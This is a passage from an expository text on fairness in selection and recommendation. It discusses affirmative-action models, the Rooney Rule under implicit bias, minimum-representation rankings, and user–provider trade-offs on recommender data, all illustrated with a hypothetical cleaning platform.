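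The numbers in this example are chosen to fit the paper's conditions. Skilled workers pass the test 70% of the time, unskilled workers fail it 80% of the time, and all other results are unclear. Workers' training costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the better job is worth 0.9 to a worker. An unskilled worker in that job costs the employer three times as much as a skilled one brings in. At first, employers give the better job to workers with unclear results only if they belong to the favoured group. The share of workers who train is 72% in the favoured group and 63% in the disadvantaged group.

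If the disadvantaged group makes up no more than about 5% of workers, employers lose least by complying through freer promotion of its members. They promote everyone in that group with an unclear test result and 61% of those who fail. The share of the group who train drops to 28%. Both groups reach the better job at the same rate, 78%, but the employers' low opinion of the disadvantaged group is more accurate than before. Coate and Loury call this a *patronizing equilibrium*. They also show that equal promotion rates always eliminate the stereotype under some conditions, for instance if the test reveals little about who has the skill.

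The defence of *k*<sub>M</sub> is that its places go only to well-rated providers. In Smit and Santos's model, careless work always gets a bad report, so Mina cannot reach a reserved place without making an effort. She has to meet the same standard as before, but the reward for meeting it is larger. With three reserved places, a well-rated marginalised provider gets 1/34 of the jobs instead of 1/37. Coate and Loury themselves prefer a similar policy, paying disadvantaged workers directly for reaching the better job rather than paying or forcing employers to promote them. In their model, such a payment generally encourages training because it makes the skill more valuable whatever standard employers set.

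The two cases also differ in what causes the gap. Coate and Loury's test is equally accurate for both groups, so a single bar for everyone would solve the problem. They set that remedy aside only because a regulator could not check that employers were applying it. When users rate one group unfairly, applying a single bar to their ratings preserves the gap.

The objection would apply to a platform that lowered the standard for a good rating, say by requiring an average of 4.5 stars from Mina and 4.8 from Dora. If bias lowers Mina's average by 0.3 stars, the different thresholds only restore equal terms, but if it lowers her average by 0.05, she can do worse work and still count as well rated. Very lenient ratings would also make careless work worthwhile, with or without reserved places.

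#### What other models and experiments add

Lowering the bar for a group can also increase its effort. In *Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection*, Celis, Huang and colleagues (2025) modelled a contest in which one group expects to gain less from winning and therefore tries less hard. They argue that giving each group its own share of the places lowers the bar for the disadvantaged group and raises its average effort. Their formulas support this when places are scarce. Suppose the groups are equally large, the disadvantaged group values a place 10% less, and there are places for 10% of candidates. Separate shares then lower that group's bar from 0.85 to 0.81 and raise the proportion who compete from about 5% to 10%, so its average effort rises from 0.045 to 0.081. But with places for 70% of candidates, its average effort falls from 0.194 to 0.189, because almost everyone in the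 group who might compete already does, and a lower bar mostly lets them do less.

Experiments have found effects in both directions. Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2021), in *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, had participants play firms and workers, with the workers labelled green or purple. In the first stage, purple workers paid more to invest in a skill, and firms learned not to hire them. Even after the costs became equal, purple workers invested less and firms hired fewer of them. When firms then received a bonus for hiring purple workers, those workers invested more and the gap almost disappeared. In this game, investing was worthwhile only for workers who were hired, so a better chance of being hired strengthened the incentive to invest.

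Dianat and colleagues contrast this with a 2013 experiment by Feltovich, Gangadharan and Kidd, in which workers invested more after the preference ended than while it was in force. There, as in Coate and Loury's model, investment benefited workers by improving their test signals, so those who knew they would be hired had little reason to invest. *Experimenting with Affirmative Action* (Kidd, Carlin and Pot, 2008), an earlier test of the same model, used a computer in place of the firms. Dianat and colleagues report that its workers invested too much rather than too little. The effect of a preference therefore depends on whether people still need to make an effort to benefit from it, as they do under *k*<sub>M</sub>.

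In a study outside the laboratory, *Affirmative action and human capital investment*, Cotton, Hickman and Price (2022) paid students according to their rank in a mathematics exam and tracked how much they studied on a website. When disadvantaged students were favoured, most of them studied more and scored higher, which Cotton and colleagues attribute to less discouragement, but the most able of them scored lower. Smit and Santos's model could not reproduce that decline because it has only two levels of effort and two ratings. On a real platform, a cleaner who is sure of a reserved place once her rating is good enough might see little reason to improve further.

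The gains from favouring a group can also fade once the preference ends. When Dianat and colleagues removed the bonus, firms again hired fewer purple workers and purple workers again invested less, though some improvement lasted where the bonus had run for twice as long. The firms' beliefs had barely changed while the bonus was in place. Smit and Santos treat the bias as fixed, so in their model the gap would return as soon as the platform set *k*<sub>M</sub> back to 0, and the platform would have to keep the reserved places until users rated both groups alike.

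## When favouring an undervalued group improves the selection itself

In Smit and Santos's model, reserved places can leave users no worse off because anyone with a good rating did their last job well, whichever group they belong to. In practice, some good cleaners are far better than others, and a platform that ranks them by unfair scores will overlook some of the best. A rule that favours the undervalued group can then raise the true quality of the selection, which would be worthwhile even for a platform that cared only about its users.

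Suppose a platform has room for two of four cleaners. Dora and Della, from the dominant group, have true qualities of 9 and 6. Mina and Maya, from the marginalised group, have true qualities of 8 and 5, but biased users halve their observed scores to 4 and 2.5. Sorting by score selects Dora and Della, with a total true quality of 15. If the platform must give one place to the marginalised group, it selects Dora and Mina instead, for a total of 17. But if Mina's true quality were 5.5, the same rule would lower the total to 14.5. The platform can't tell these cases apart, since Mina's score is below Della's in both. So the rule helps on average only if people who look worse than Della because of the bias are, on average, better than she is.

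### One place among the finalists

The best-known rule of this kind is the *Rooney Rule*. In 2002 the National Football League began requiring teams to interview at least one minority candidate when hiring a head coach. Companies such as Amazon and Facebook later adopted versions of the rule. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, worked out when the rule makes the finalists better.

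In their model, a committee picks *k* finalists from a large pool. For every candidate from the majority there are α candidates from the undervalued group, so α = 1 means equally large groups. True quality has the same distribution in both groups, a *power law*, in which the chance that a candidate's quality is at least *t* is

$$t^{-(1+\delta)}.$$

With δ = 1, a quarter of candidates have a quality of 2 or more and one in a hundred has 10 or more. A few candidates are therefore far better than the rest, which Kleinberg and Raghavan consider realistic for measures such as a scientist's citations. The committee sees the true quality of majority candidates but unknowingly divides everyone else's by a *discount factor*, β. If it knew β, it could correct those scores by multiplying them by β and would need no rule.

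The rule changes the list only when all *k* finalists come from the majority. The committee must then replace the weakest finalist with the top candidate from the undervalued group. That candidate really is the group's best, because dividing all the group's scores by the same number doesn't change their order.

For two finalists, and with *q* = δ/(1 + δ) and *c* = αβ<sup>−(1+δ)</sup>, Kleinberg and Raghavan's condition for the rule to raise expected quality can be rearranged as

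$$\alpha^{1/(1+\delta)}\left[(1+c)^{1+q}-c^{\,q}\,(1+c+q)\right]>q.$$

With equally large groups and δ = 1, this becomes

$$2\,(1+\beta^2)^{3/2}>\beta^3+3\beta^2+2,$$

which holds once β exceeds about 1.85. Below that, the rule lowers expected quality. The table applies their formulas to this case.

| Discount factor β | Lists that the rule changes | Changes that bring in a better finalist | Newcomer's average quality relative to the displaced finalist's |
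|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 35% | 28% | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 48% | 48% | 0.88 |
| 1.7 | 55% | 55% | 0.95 |
| 1.85 | 60% | 58% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 81% | 69% | 1.27 |

When the discount is small, candidates who look worse usually are worse, so the rule mostly overturns correct decisions. At β = 1.7, the newcomer is better more often than not, but average quality still falls a little because the committee occasionally loses an exceptional candidate.

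A discount factor of 1.85 is a large bias. The 15% bias in Mina's invented case divides her group's average score by only 1.18 (1/0.85). If quality followed this power law, reserving one of two places at that level of bias would make the selection clearly worse.

#### Group size and the number of finalists

The threshold also depends on how many candidates the group has and how many finalists there are. With δ = 1, Kleinberg and Raghavan's formula for large pools gives these minimum discount factors:

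| Size of the undervalued group relative to the majority | 2 finalists | 3 finalists | 5 finalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.85 | 1.45 | 1.23 |
| Half | 2.86 | 1.78 | 1.37 |
| A quarter | Never | 3.05 | 1.72 |

The "never" is easiest to see with a committee that ranks every majority candidate above everyone else. Without the rule, it picks the two best majority candidates. With δ = 1, the second best has on average half the quality of the best. So does the best person in a group a quarter of the size, because the expected maximum grows with the square root of the group's size. Replacing the second majority candidate with that person therefore gains nothing on average even under total bias, and it loses quality under a weaker bias.

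The rule is safer with longer lists because replacing the fifth finalist risks less than replacing the second, who is stronger. A longer all-majority list is also stronger evidence of bias. If the groups are equally large and the committee is unbiased, all five finalists come from the majority in only one in 32 searches on average.

Cleaning is perhaps less like writing famous papers, because a flat can only get so clean. For quality with an upper limit, two finalists and equally large groups, Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the rule raises expected quality whenever the pool is large enough and the bias makes even the best undervalued candidates appear clearly below the top. But the gain can be tiny. If each group has 50 candidates with qualities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best undervalued candidate averages 0.98, and the second-best candidate in the other group, whom the rule replaces,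 averages 0.96.

### Minimum numbers throughout a ranking

Platforms show ranked lists, so guaranteeing a group one place near the bottom helps it little. Zehlike and colleagues illustrate this with eight college applicants, half of them women, whom a university interviews in order of rank. Sorting by score puts one woman in the top four, in third place. Replacing the fourth applicant with the next woman balances the top four, but the first two interviews still go to men. To balance the top two as well, the university has to move the highest-scoring woman up to second place.

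Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2020), in *Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, studied rules of this second kind, which set a minimum number of candidates from the undervalued group for the top place, the top two, the top three and so on. They assumed the same form of bias as Kleinberg and Raghavan and proved that for any set of candidates there are minimums that recover the best possible ranking, however large the bias.

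The proof derives those minimums from the correct ranking. Suppose six cleaners have true qualities of 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5, the 9, 7 and 6 belong to the marginalised group, and bias halves the marginalised cleaners' scores. Sorting by observed score gives the order 10, 8, 5, 9, 7, 6. The minimums for the top one, two, three, four, five and six places are the numbers of marginalised cleaners in those places in the correct order, which are 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3. The platform now puts the 10 first. Second place must go to a marginalised cleaner, so the platform picks the 9, who has the highest score in that group. Third place is open to either group, so it goes to the 8. Filling the remaining places the same way restores the correct order.

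This works because the bias preserves the order within each group. The platform also never includes more marginalised cleaners than it has to, since their scores are too low. A bias that cut their scores to a tenth would produce the same final list.

But choosing the minimums requires knowing the correct ranking. Celis and colleagues show that no fixed rule can avoid this in general. For example, with one candidate from each group, the first should rank higher if their true qualities are 2 and 1, and the second should if they are 1 and 2. A strong enough bias produces the same observed order in both cases, so a rule that corrects the order in the second case makes it wrong in the first.

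#### Why proportional minimums come close

If both groups have the same distribution of true quality, the platform can make a good guess at how many of the best candidates come from each group. Group membership is then unrelated to true rank, so a group that makes up half of the pool will on average fill half of the top 10, half of the top 100, and so on. The group's share varies less by chance in longer lists. In the true top 100 out of 1,000 candidates, the number from that group typically differs from 50 by about five.

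Celis and colleagues prove that when quality is evenly spread, proportional minimums recover nearly all of the lost quality, and the remaining loss shrinks as the list gets longer. For example, suppose a platform selects 100 people from two groups of 500, with qualities spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it divides one group's scores by 1.5, it selects the top fifth of the other group, whose average quality is 0.90. If it must give each group half of the places, it selects the top tenth of both, whose average quality is 0.95, about the same as that of the best 100 people overall.

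These minimums don't depend on the size of the bias. The right number of reserved places, *k*<sub>M</sub>, rose with ε only because those places topped up a random draw to reach a fixed target of half the list. A platform that fixes the group's share of the list directly doesn't have to estimate ε, but it must assume that the groups are equally good. Celis and colleagues see this as an advantage over asking evaluators to correct their own scores, since the right correction may be unknown and an openly prejudiced evaluator can give lower scores.

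#### Tests on entrance-exam scores

Celis and colleagues tested the minimums on less regular distributions, using the 2009 scores of 384,977 people who took the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Men averaged 30.8 points and women 21.2, and men's scores varied more.

Their first simulation treated the scores as true quality and added an artificial bias by dividing women's scores by 2 or 4. In samples of 1,000 candidates, requiring a minimum number of women in the top 100 improved the selection for minimums up to women's share of the pool, and the best minimum came close to the correct ranking. With no added bias, only very high minimums did noticeable harm. A simulation with scientists' citation counts gave similar results. These tests show that the method can cope with realistic distributions, but they are not evidence that anyone was biased, because the researchers added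 the bias themselves.

The second simulation assumed instead that the exam understates women's ability, and raised their scores until their average matched men's. With 10,000 places to fill, a minimum share for women of between 11% and 19.4% improved the average quality of those admitted, and 15% was best. Women were about 25% of those who took the exam, so a proportional minimum would have produced a worse intake than no minimum. This is probably because women's adjusted scores still varied less than men's, and fewer of them were at the very top. Equal averages are therefore not enough for proportional minimums to work well when a selection takes only the top few per cent.

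#### People who belong to two undervalued groups

Separate minimums for women and for Black candidates can also fail when some candidates belong to both groups. Suppose that White men, White women, Black men and Black women each make up a quarter of candidates, with evenly spread quality, and that an employer hires half of all candidates. At least half of those hired must be women and at least half must be Black, but the employer is so biased that it prefers almost any White man to anyone else. It can then hire nearly all of the White men and fill the other places with Black women. This meets both minimums, but it selects whole groups regardless of quality and excludes every White woman and Black man. The total quality of those hired is two thirds of what it could have been.

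Mehrotra, Pradelski and Vishnoi (2022), in *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, proved that in a case like this even the best separate minimums recover at most about 8/9 of the possible quality when the bias is extreme. Nearly proportional minimums for each of the four combinations recover almost all of it if there are enough candidates. On a platform, the combinations could quickly become too small for that, particularly in a single city.

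### Groups that stay unknown

So far, we have considered selections made only once. When users or employers choose repeatedly, favouring an undervalued group may have a second benefit, because each choice also produces information. In Monachou and Ashlagi's model, a low initial opinion of minority workers delays the reviews that would correct it.

Mistaken beliefs aren't necessary for this kind of problem. Che, Kim and Zhong (2020), in *Statistical Discrimination in Ratings-Guided Markets*, modelled a platform with two equally good groups and a rating rule that treats them identically. Sellers' quality changes from time to time, and a rating that has become wrong can be corrected only after a job. Let *s* be the monthly rate at which good sellers turn bad and bad ones turn good, *j* the number of jobs that a well-rated seller gets each month, and *a* the chance that a job corrects a wrong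 rating. In these symbols, the share of well-rated sellers who really are good is

$$\frac{s+j\,a}{2s+j\,a}.$$

Suppose *s* is 0.1 and *a* is 0.5. If well-rated sellers in one group get four jobs a month and those in the other group get one, the shares are 95% and 86%. Buyers who notice this are right to trust a good rating more when the seller is from the busier group, and their preference keeps that group busier. Another market could settle into the same pattern with the groups reversed. The survey *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) calls this a "learning trap".

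The trap doesn't always exist. Che and colleagues find it when buyers and sellers can meet easily and ratings track quality moderately well. So a platform that improves its search and ratings could create discrimination that wasn't there before. The trap also requires buyers to see which group a seller belongs to, which Smit and Santos rule out.

#### A preference that ends

Komiyama and Noda (2020), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, argue that a temporary preference can get a market out of a similar trap. In their model, employers are unprejudiced but have to learn from past hires how to read each group's qualifications. A modest reference letter, for instance, may mean different things in different cultures. If a few early hires from a minority happen to turn out badly, employers can underestimate the group, stop hiring from it and never discover their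 mistake. An overestimate gets corrected, because employers keep hiring from the group and find that the hires do worse than expected.

Komiyama and Noda measure the total loss from not hiring the best available candidate, which depends heavily on the relative size of the groups. If the groups are alike and supply equal numbers of candidates, the loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of hires. This means that 100 times as many hires cause about ten times the loss, so the average loss per hire shrinks towards zero. If one group is smaller, the expected loss grows in proportion to the number of hires, which means that employers never fully learn to pick the best candidate.

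Komiyama and Noda propose a subsidy for hiring people about whom employers are still uncertain. It shrinks as data accumulate, and in their preferred version it stops once employers know enough to keep learning without it. That would address the problem in Dianat and colleagues' experiment, where the bonus ended before firms' beliefs had changed much. Komiyama and Noda are less sure about the Rooney Rule and would prefer to use it temporarily, because it gives overlooked candidates a chance to show what they can do but can also take interviews away from better majority candidates.

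Some experimental evidence suggests that people learn from choices they were required to make. In *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias* (Celis, Hays and colleagues, 2020), online participants repeatedly picked from tiles of two colours, aiming for the highest true values. The displayed values were too low for one colour, and participants saw the true values only after each choice. Those who had to pick a minimum number of the undervalued colour went on to choose more of it than the rule required, without a large loss of value. This result may not carry over to choices between people, because somebody who dislikes a group may not update as readily as somebody who misreads a number.

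All of these remedies depend on a hire eventually revealing how good the provider is. That seems roughly true for drivers on BlaBlaCar, but not on a platform where users keep reporting some of Mina's good work as bad, so a temporary preference would not be enough there.

### How the result looks to a biased employer

A hiring rule can improve the selection without the employer noticing. *Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints* (Aminian, Manshadi and Niazadeh, 2025) simulates an employer who pays to inspect candidates one at a time and hires up to 20 out of 60. Half of the candidates belong to a group whose interview results understate their quality, and the employer treats the results as accurate. The simulation compares the employer's best strategy with and without a rule requiring the same expected number of hires from each group.

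When the interviews showed 70% of the undervalued group's true quality, the employer without the equal-hiring rule hired about ten more people from the other group. The rule reduced the value of the hires by less than 6% as measured by interview results, which Aminian and colleagues call the short-term outcome. It raised the hires' true quality, the long-term outcome. As the bias got worse, true quality fell quickly without the rule and stayed almost constant with it.

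The discount factor here is 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Under Kleinberg and Raghavan's power law, that would be too low for the Rooney Rule to help when there are two finalists. But the employer in this simulation hires many more people, and their qualities differ less.

A platform could run into the same difference between short-term and long-term outcomes. If it reserves places for people users underrate, the average rating on its lists may fall even though users get better work. If the platform tested this change in an experiment and judged it by star ratings, it would then reject a design that had helped users.

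Equal hiring worked less well when the bias was extreme. When the employer valued candidates from the undervalued group at 10% of their true quality, an average one seemed worth about 3.6, and inspecting one cost between 3 and 6. The employer therefore had little reason to inspect them and could keep the numbers equal only by leaving some places empty. Aminian and colleagues suggest a smaller quota in such cases.

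### When the argument fails

Everything above assumes that bias causes the gap in scores. The earlier example with two groups of 500 shows how much this assumption matters. The table gives the average true quality of the 100 people selected when one group's observed scores are lower by a factor of 1.05 or 1.5.

| Gap in observed scores | Cause of the gap | No minimum | Half of the places for each group |
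|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.05 | Bias | 0.948 | 0.950 |
| Factor of 1.05 | Real difference | 0.930 | 0.927 |
| Factor of 1.5 | Bias | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Factor of 1.5 | Real difference | 0.90 | 0.79 |

When the gap is small, setting a minimum for the undervalued group hardly changes the quality of the selection. The platform already selects 39 people from that group without one, and the small gain if the gap comes from bias is about equal to the loss if it reflects a real difference. A preference then has to be justified by fairness. When the gap is large, a minimum can improve quality more, but mistaking a real difference for bias lowers quality about twice as much as correcting a real bias raises it.

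Kleinberg and Raghavan's rule can be even more sensitive to a real difference in quality between the groups. Suppose one group's scores are half as high as the other's, the groups are equally large, δ is 1 and there are two finalists. If bias explains the whole gap, the people the rule brings in are on average 4.5% better than those they replace. If the lower-scored group's true quality is just 5% lower than the other's, that advantage disappears.

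Past decisions can't settle the question. Kleinberg and Raghavan derive an estimate of β from how often a committee chose someone from the undervalued group. If it made *m* choices and *N* of them went to that group, the estimate is

$$\hat\beta=\left[\left(\frac{m}{N}-1\right)\alpha\right]^{1/(1+\delta)}.$$

With equally large groups and δ = 1, two choices out of ten give an estimate of 2. But the formula relies on the groups being equally good, so any real difference in quality would also show up as bias.

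Proportional minimums also work less well on short lists, because they rely on averages. When two equally good groups supply equally many candidates, the true best four include fewer than two people from a given group 31% of the time. In those cases, requiring two from that group would push out someone better. These chance imbalances mostly even out in a list of a hundred, but a user looking for a cleaner may see only a handful of names.

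Noise is a different problem from bias, and Kleinberg and Raghavan leave it for later work. Suppose true quality follows the same bell curve in both groups, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One group's scores are exact. The other's contain random errors as large as the real differences between people, perhaps because its members have few reviews, but these errors raise scores as often as they lower them. A platform that selects the top tenth by score will pick about 14% of the group with noisy scores and only 6% of the group with exact ones, because errors inflate many of the highest scores. The average true quality of everyone selected is 1.39. Selecting the top tenth of each group instead raises that average to 1.50.

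Mehrotra and colleagues mention earlier research in which such minimums also improved selection when one group's scores were noisier. But in this example the improvement comes from giving more places to the group that the platform measures accurately. Reserving extra places for the less familiar group would lower quality further, although it might still be worthwhile if the platform learned enough from the extra jobs.

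## Measuring the trade-off on recommender data and live platforms

Researchers on recommender systems have measured the trade-off between users and providers on real data, such as film ratings, product reviews and recruiters' searches. They define users' welfare as *match quality*, or how relevant the recommended items are to each user, whereas Smit and Santos define UX as the share of providers who make an effort. These studies also treat the quality of every item as fixed, so in them a fairer ranking can change how well users are matched but not how hard providers work.

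### Drawing a front from data

Researchers start with a table of *relevance scores* between 0 and 1, one for each pair of user and provider, which a recommender estimates from past clicks, purchases or ratings. To draw a Pareto front, they set a minimum exposure for every provider, for example that at least 20 users must see each cleaner, and find the lists that are most relevant to users under that condition. They then raise the minimum and solve again. Plotting the average relevance of each solution against its minimum exposure gives the front.

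Seputis, Timans and Verma (2026), in *Equity by Design?*, write the problem as follows. There are *m* users, each of whom sees a list of *k* providers. The relevance of provider *j* to user *i* is ρ<sub>ij</sub>, and *w*<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if the platform shows *j* to *i* and 0 if it doesn't. The platform chooses the lists that maximise

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}\frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\,\rho_{ij}}{\max_j \rho_{ij}}$$

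subject to

$$\sum_j w_{ij}=k\ \text{ for every user},\qquad \sum_i w_{ij}\ \ge\ \text{minimum exposure}\ \text{ for every provider}.$$

Dividing by each user's best match stops users who like everything from counting more than users who are hard to please. The lists contain *mk* places in total, so the minimum number guaranteed to each of the *n* providers cannot exceed *mk*/*n*. Researchers call it full fairness when this minimum is as high as possible.

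### When fairness to providers is free

How much a minimum reduces average relevance depends on how much users' tastes differ. Suppose 100 users each see one cleaner, either Dora or Mina. A user's preferred cleaner has a relevance of 0.9 and the other one 0.6. The table shows average relevance when all, most or half of the users prefer Dora.

| Minimum number of users for each cleaner | All 100 prefer Dora | 80 prefer Dora | 50 prefer Dora |
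|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 35 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

If half the users prefer Dora and half prefer Mina, the most relevant recommendations already split the work equally, so even the strictest minimum causes no loss. If everyone prefers Dora, each user the platform sends to Mina loses 0.3.

Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg (2024), in *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, call fairness "free" when it doesn't make users worse off. They studied recommendations of one item per user and measured the welfare of the worst-off user rather than the average. For two types of users with exactly opposite tastes, they proved that full fairness reduces this welfare more as one type becomes a larger majority of the population.

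They also built a prototype recommender for computer science papers on the preprint server arXiv. It estimated how well a new paper suited a researcher by comparing its text with the researcher's earlier papers. Without a guaranteed minimum for each paper, more than 47% of papers had practically no chance of reaching anyone. In samples of 200 papers and 500 researchers, the platform could guarantee every paper up to 90% of the highest possible minimum while only slightly worsening recommendations for the worst-off researcher. Raising the guarantee from 90% to 100% worsened them much more. As expected from the theory, recommendations worsened more among researchers with similar interests.

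Fairness between providers may be harder to achieve without worsening user experience on a cleaning platform than in research paper recommendations. Most people want roughly the same thing from a cleaner, although distance and available dates make different cleaners suit different users. Greenwood and colleagues advise platforms to set minimums across the whole population instead of within sub-markets, where tastes vary less. A cleaning platform can't fully follow that advice, because a user in Chicago can't use a cleaner in Boston.

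#### Who bears the cost

When a minimum does make users worse off, the platform can keep the total loss low by choosing users who seem to mind least. New users are likely candidates. If 80 of 100 known users prefer Dora, the platform's best guess for a newcomer is the average, 0.84 for Dora and 0.66 for Mina. The loss from sending the newcomer to Mina therefore appears to be 0.18, compared with 0.3 for a known fan of Dora. This is correct on average, but four out of five newcomers would lose the full 0.3.

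Greenwood and colleagues proved that a minimum can make recommendations for new users arbitrarily worse in this way. In their data, the minimum had little effect, but only because the worst-off new user already got very poor recommendations without it.

### Why longer lists cost more

Most platforms show more than one provider at a time. Seputis and colleagues solved the problem above for lists of one, five and ten items, using film ratings from MovieLens, product reviews from Amazon and synthetic data. With one item per user, average utility barely fell as they raised the minimum. With ten items and full fairness, average utility fell by 15–25%, depending on the dataset.

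Users may have different favourites but similar second choices. Suppose there are four cleaners, A, B, C and D, and each is the favourite of 25 out of 100 users. A's fans have B as their second choice, and everyone else has A. A user's favourite has a relevance of 0.9, their second choice 0.7 and the other two cleaners 0.4. With one place per list, showing users their favourites gives every cleaner 25 users, so equal exposure doesn't reduce relevance. With two places, the most relevant lists show A to all 100 users, B to 50, and C and D to 25 each. Equal exposure means 50 users each, so 50 users must see a cleaner with a relevance of 0.4 instead of one with 0.7. This lowers the average total relevance of a list from 1.60 to 1.45, or by 9%.

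The finding that fairness barely reduces user experience when each user gets one recommendation may not be informative for MovieLens. The full table has 943 users and 1,680 films, so one film per user cannot cover every film. The highest possible minimum across films is then zero, and any set of recommendations counts as fully fair. If the experiment used the full table, fairness could not have reduced user experience there, whatever users' tastes were. The other two datasets do test the trade-off, because they have equal numbers of users and items, and full fairness required recommending each item to exactly one user.

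Full fairness is also an extreme demand, since it gives the worst product on Amazon as many places in recommendation lists as the best. On a sample of 500 users and 500 items from the Amazon data, with ten items per list, guaranteeing each item at least half that many places left normalised user utility at 0.95, which suggests a loss of about 5%.

The calculations don't account for popular items running out. When Seputis and colleagues simulated purchases with limited stock, moderate minimums often increased the share of stock that sold, because fewer users competed for the same items. Cleaners' time is limited too. Dora can only do so many jobs a week, and a list of fully booked cleaners is no use to users. Seputis and colleagues also found that moderate minimums could raise simulated revenue, but this is weaker evidence because they assumed that less popular items were worth more to the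 platform, which builds in a gain from showing them.

### Protecting individuals is not the same as protecting groups

These minimums apply to each provider separately. Suppose 600 users each see one of six equally good cleaners, three like Dora and three like Mina, and the platform guarantees every cleaner 50 users. It could meet the guarantee by giving each cleaner in Mina's group 50 users and each in Dora's group 150, but Mina's group would then get a third as much exposure as Dora's. Only full fairness, with a minimum of 100 users per cleaner, would ensure that both groups got equal exposure.

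However, a platform can set such a minimum without knowing who belongs to which group, which is partly why Greenwood and colleagues chose individual fairness. Lowering *k*<sub>G</sub> under equal treatment doesn't require that knowledge either. If providers could respond, the minimum would also protect careless ones, as lowering *k*<sub>G</sub> does.

The number of lists an item appears in is only a rough measure of exposure, because users look mostly at the top of each list. *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* (2026) gives more weight to higher places, adds up the exposure of all of a provider's items and compares the total with a target share. The paper's target is an equal chance for each provider, but a platform concerned about groups could set targets for groups instead.

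### Grading a recommender by its distance from the front

A front can also show how much room a recommender has to improve. *Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance in Recommender Systems with Pareto Frontier* (Rampisela, Ruotsalo and colleagues, 2025) starts with the most relevant lists possible, built from items the user liked in a held-out part of their history. It then repeatedly replaces the most exposed item with a rarely shown one, beginning where users would lose least, until exposure is as even as possible. The relevance and fairness scores along the way form the front.

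A recommender's grade is its distance from a chosen point on that front. The researchers used the midpoint, which weights relevance and fairness equally. In their illustration, the midpoint scores 0.766 on both measures.

| Recommender | Relevance | Fairness | Average | Distance from the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

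A simple average ranks A first, even though its recommendations are mostly irrelevant. C is closest to the midpoint. In tests of 16 recommenders on six datasets, the average and the distance to the midpoint gave different best recommenders in 29% of comparisons. The recommender closest to the midpoint never had the most relevant results.

"Distance to Pareto Frontier" measures the distance to a chosen point on the front, here the midpoint, rather than to the nearest point. If the front also contained a design with a relevance of 1.0 and a fairness of 0.4, that design would be 0.43 from the midpoint. It would get a worse grade than C, even though the midpoint beats C on both measures and no available design would beat the new one on both. The grade therefore depends on how much the evaluator cares about each goal, and Rampisela and colleagues allow for this by letting the evaluator choose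 another point.

On two of the datasets, videos and jokes, the front came close to perfect scores for both fairness and relevance under most relevance measures. This suggests that recommendations can in principle be made fair without losing much relevance, though a real recommender has to predict what users will like, while the front is computed from what they actually liked.

#### Scores for single items can miss the front

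Many recommenders give each item a score and sort by it. Singh, Kash and Ohannessian (2026), in *Scoring Is Not Enough*, proved that this method cannot always reach the best trade-offs between relevance and group fairness, even when the score accounts for group membership. This is because an item's effect on fairness depends on the rest of the list, while its relevance does not. (This is a different Singh from the one who wrote with Joachims.)

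Suppose all cleaners are equally good, and the platform wants the two groups' total exposure in each list to be as equal as possible. With the position weights used for the six job applicants, the top three places count as 1, 0.63 and 0.5. If a list has one cleaner from Dora's group and two from Mina's, the platform should put Dora's group first, which gives Dora's group a total of 1 and Mina's 1.13. Putting Mina's group first would give Dora's group 0.5 and Mina's 1.63. If the list has two cleaners from Dora's group and one from Mina's, Mina's group should come first. A fixed score always puts the same group first, so it gets one of these lists wrong.

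Adding randomness to the scores doesn't solve this when each list has to be fair. In tests on synthetic data, Singh and colleagues got much closer to the front by building the list one place at a time while keeping the four most promising versions. On data about criminal defendants, this method was at least roughly as good as scoring at every fairness weight, and it was clearly better at high weights. Smit and Santos's reserved places also apply to the whole list, so they avoid this limitation.

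### When the data understate a provider's value

All of these fronts are calculated as if the scores were correct. Suppose Dora and Mina are both truly worth 0.8 to a user, but Mina's score in the data is 0.7. Showing Mina instead of Dora then appears to give the user 0.1 less value, even though the user loses nothing.

More generally, let *s* be the share of users whom the platform moves from Dora to Mina, and *e* the amount by which the data understate Mina's value. Then

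$$\text{measured loss}=\text{true loss}+s\,e.$$

If the platform moves half of Dora's users to Mina, the measured average falls from 0.80 to 0.75, whatever Mina is really worth.

| Mina's true value | Measured change in average relevance | True change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 0.75 | −0.05 | −0.025 |
| 0.80 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 0.90 | −0.05 | +0.05 |

In the last row, favouring Mina makes users better off, as in the theorems on selection from biased scores. Testing on held-back data doesn't expose the error, because that data comes from the same biased records. The 15–25% loss that Seputis and colleagues measured could therefore be too high, but nobody can tell by how much from those datasets. It could also be too low if the recommender overstates the value of rarely shown items.

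Data can understate an item's value because few people have seen it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a campaign on a content platform meant to weaken users' engagement loops. The campaign promoted selected content, but this raised late-night engagement by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%. The promotion revealed demand that ordinary recommendations had not uncovered, and the algorithm kept recommending more of that content for weeks after the experiment. The study did not compare groups of providers, and more late-night scrolling is hardly a gain in welfare, but the results show that a recommender can badly underestimate what people will choose.

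#### A correction that helped users

LinkedIn, the professional networking site, found such an error in its "People Also Viewed" feature, which shows members other profiles that may interest them. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) reports that women were more likely than men with the same score to end up making connections. The algorithm was therefore scoring women too low.

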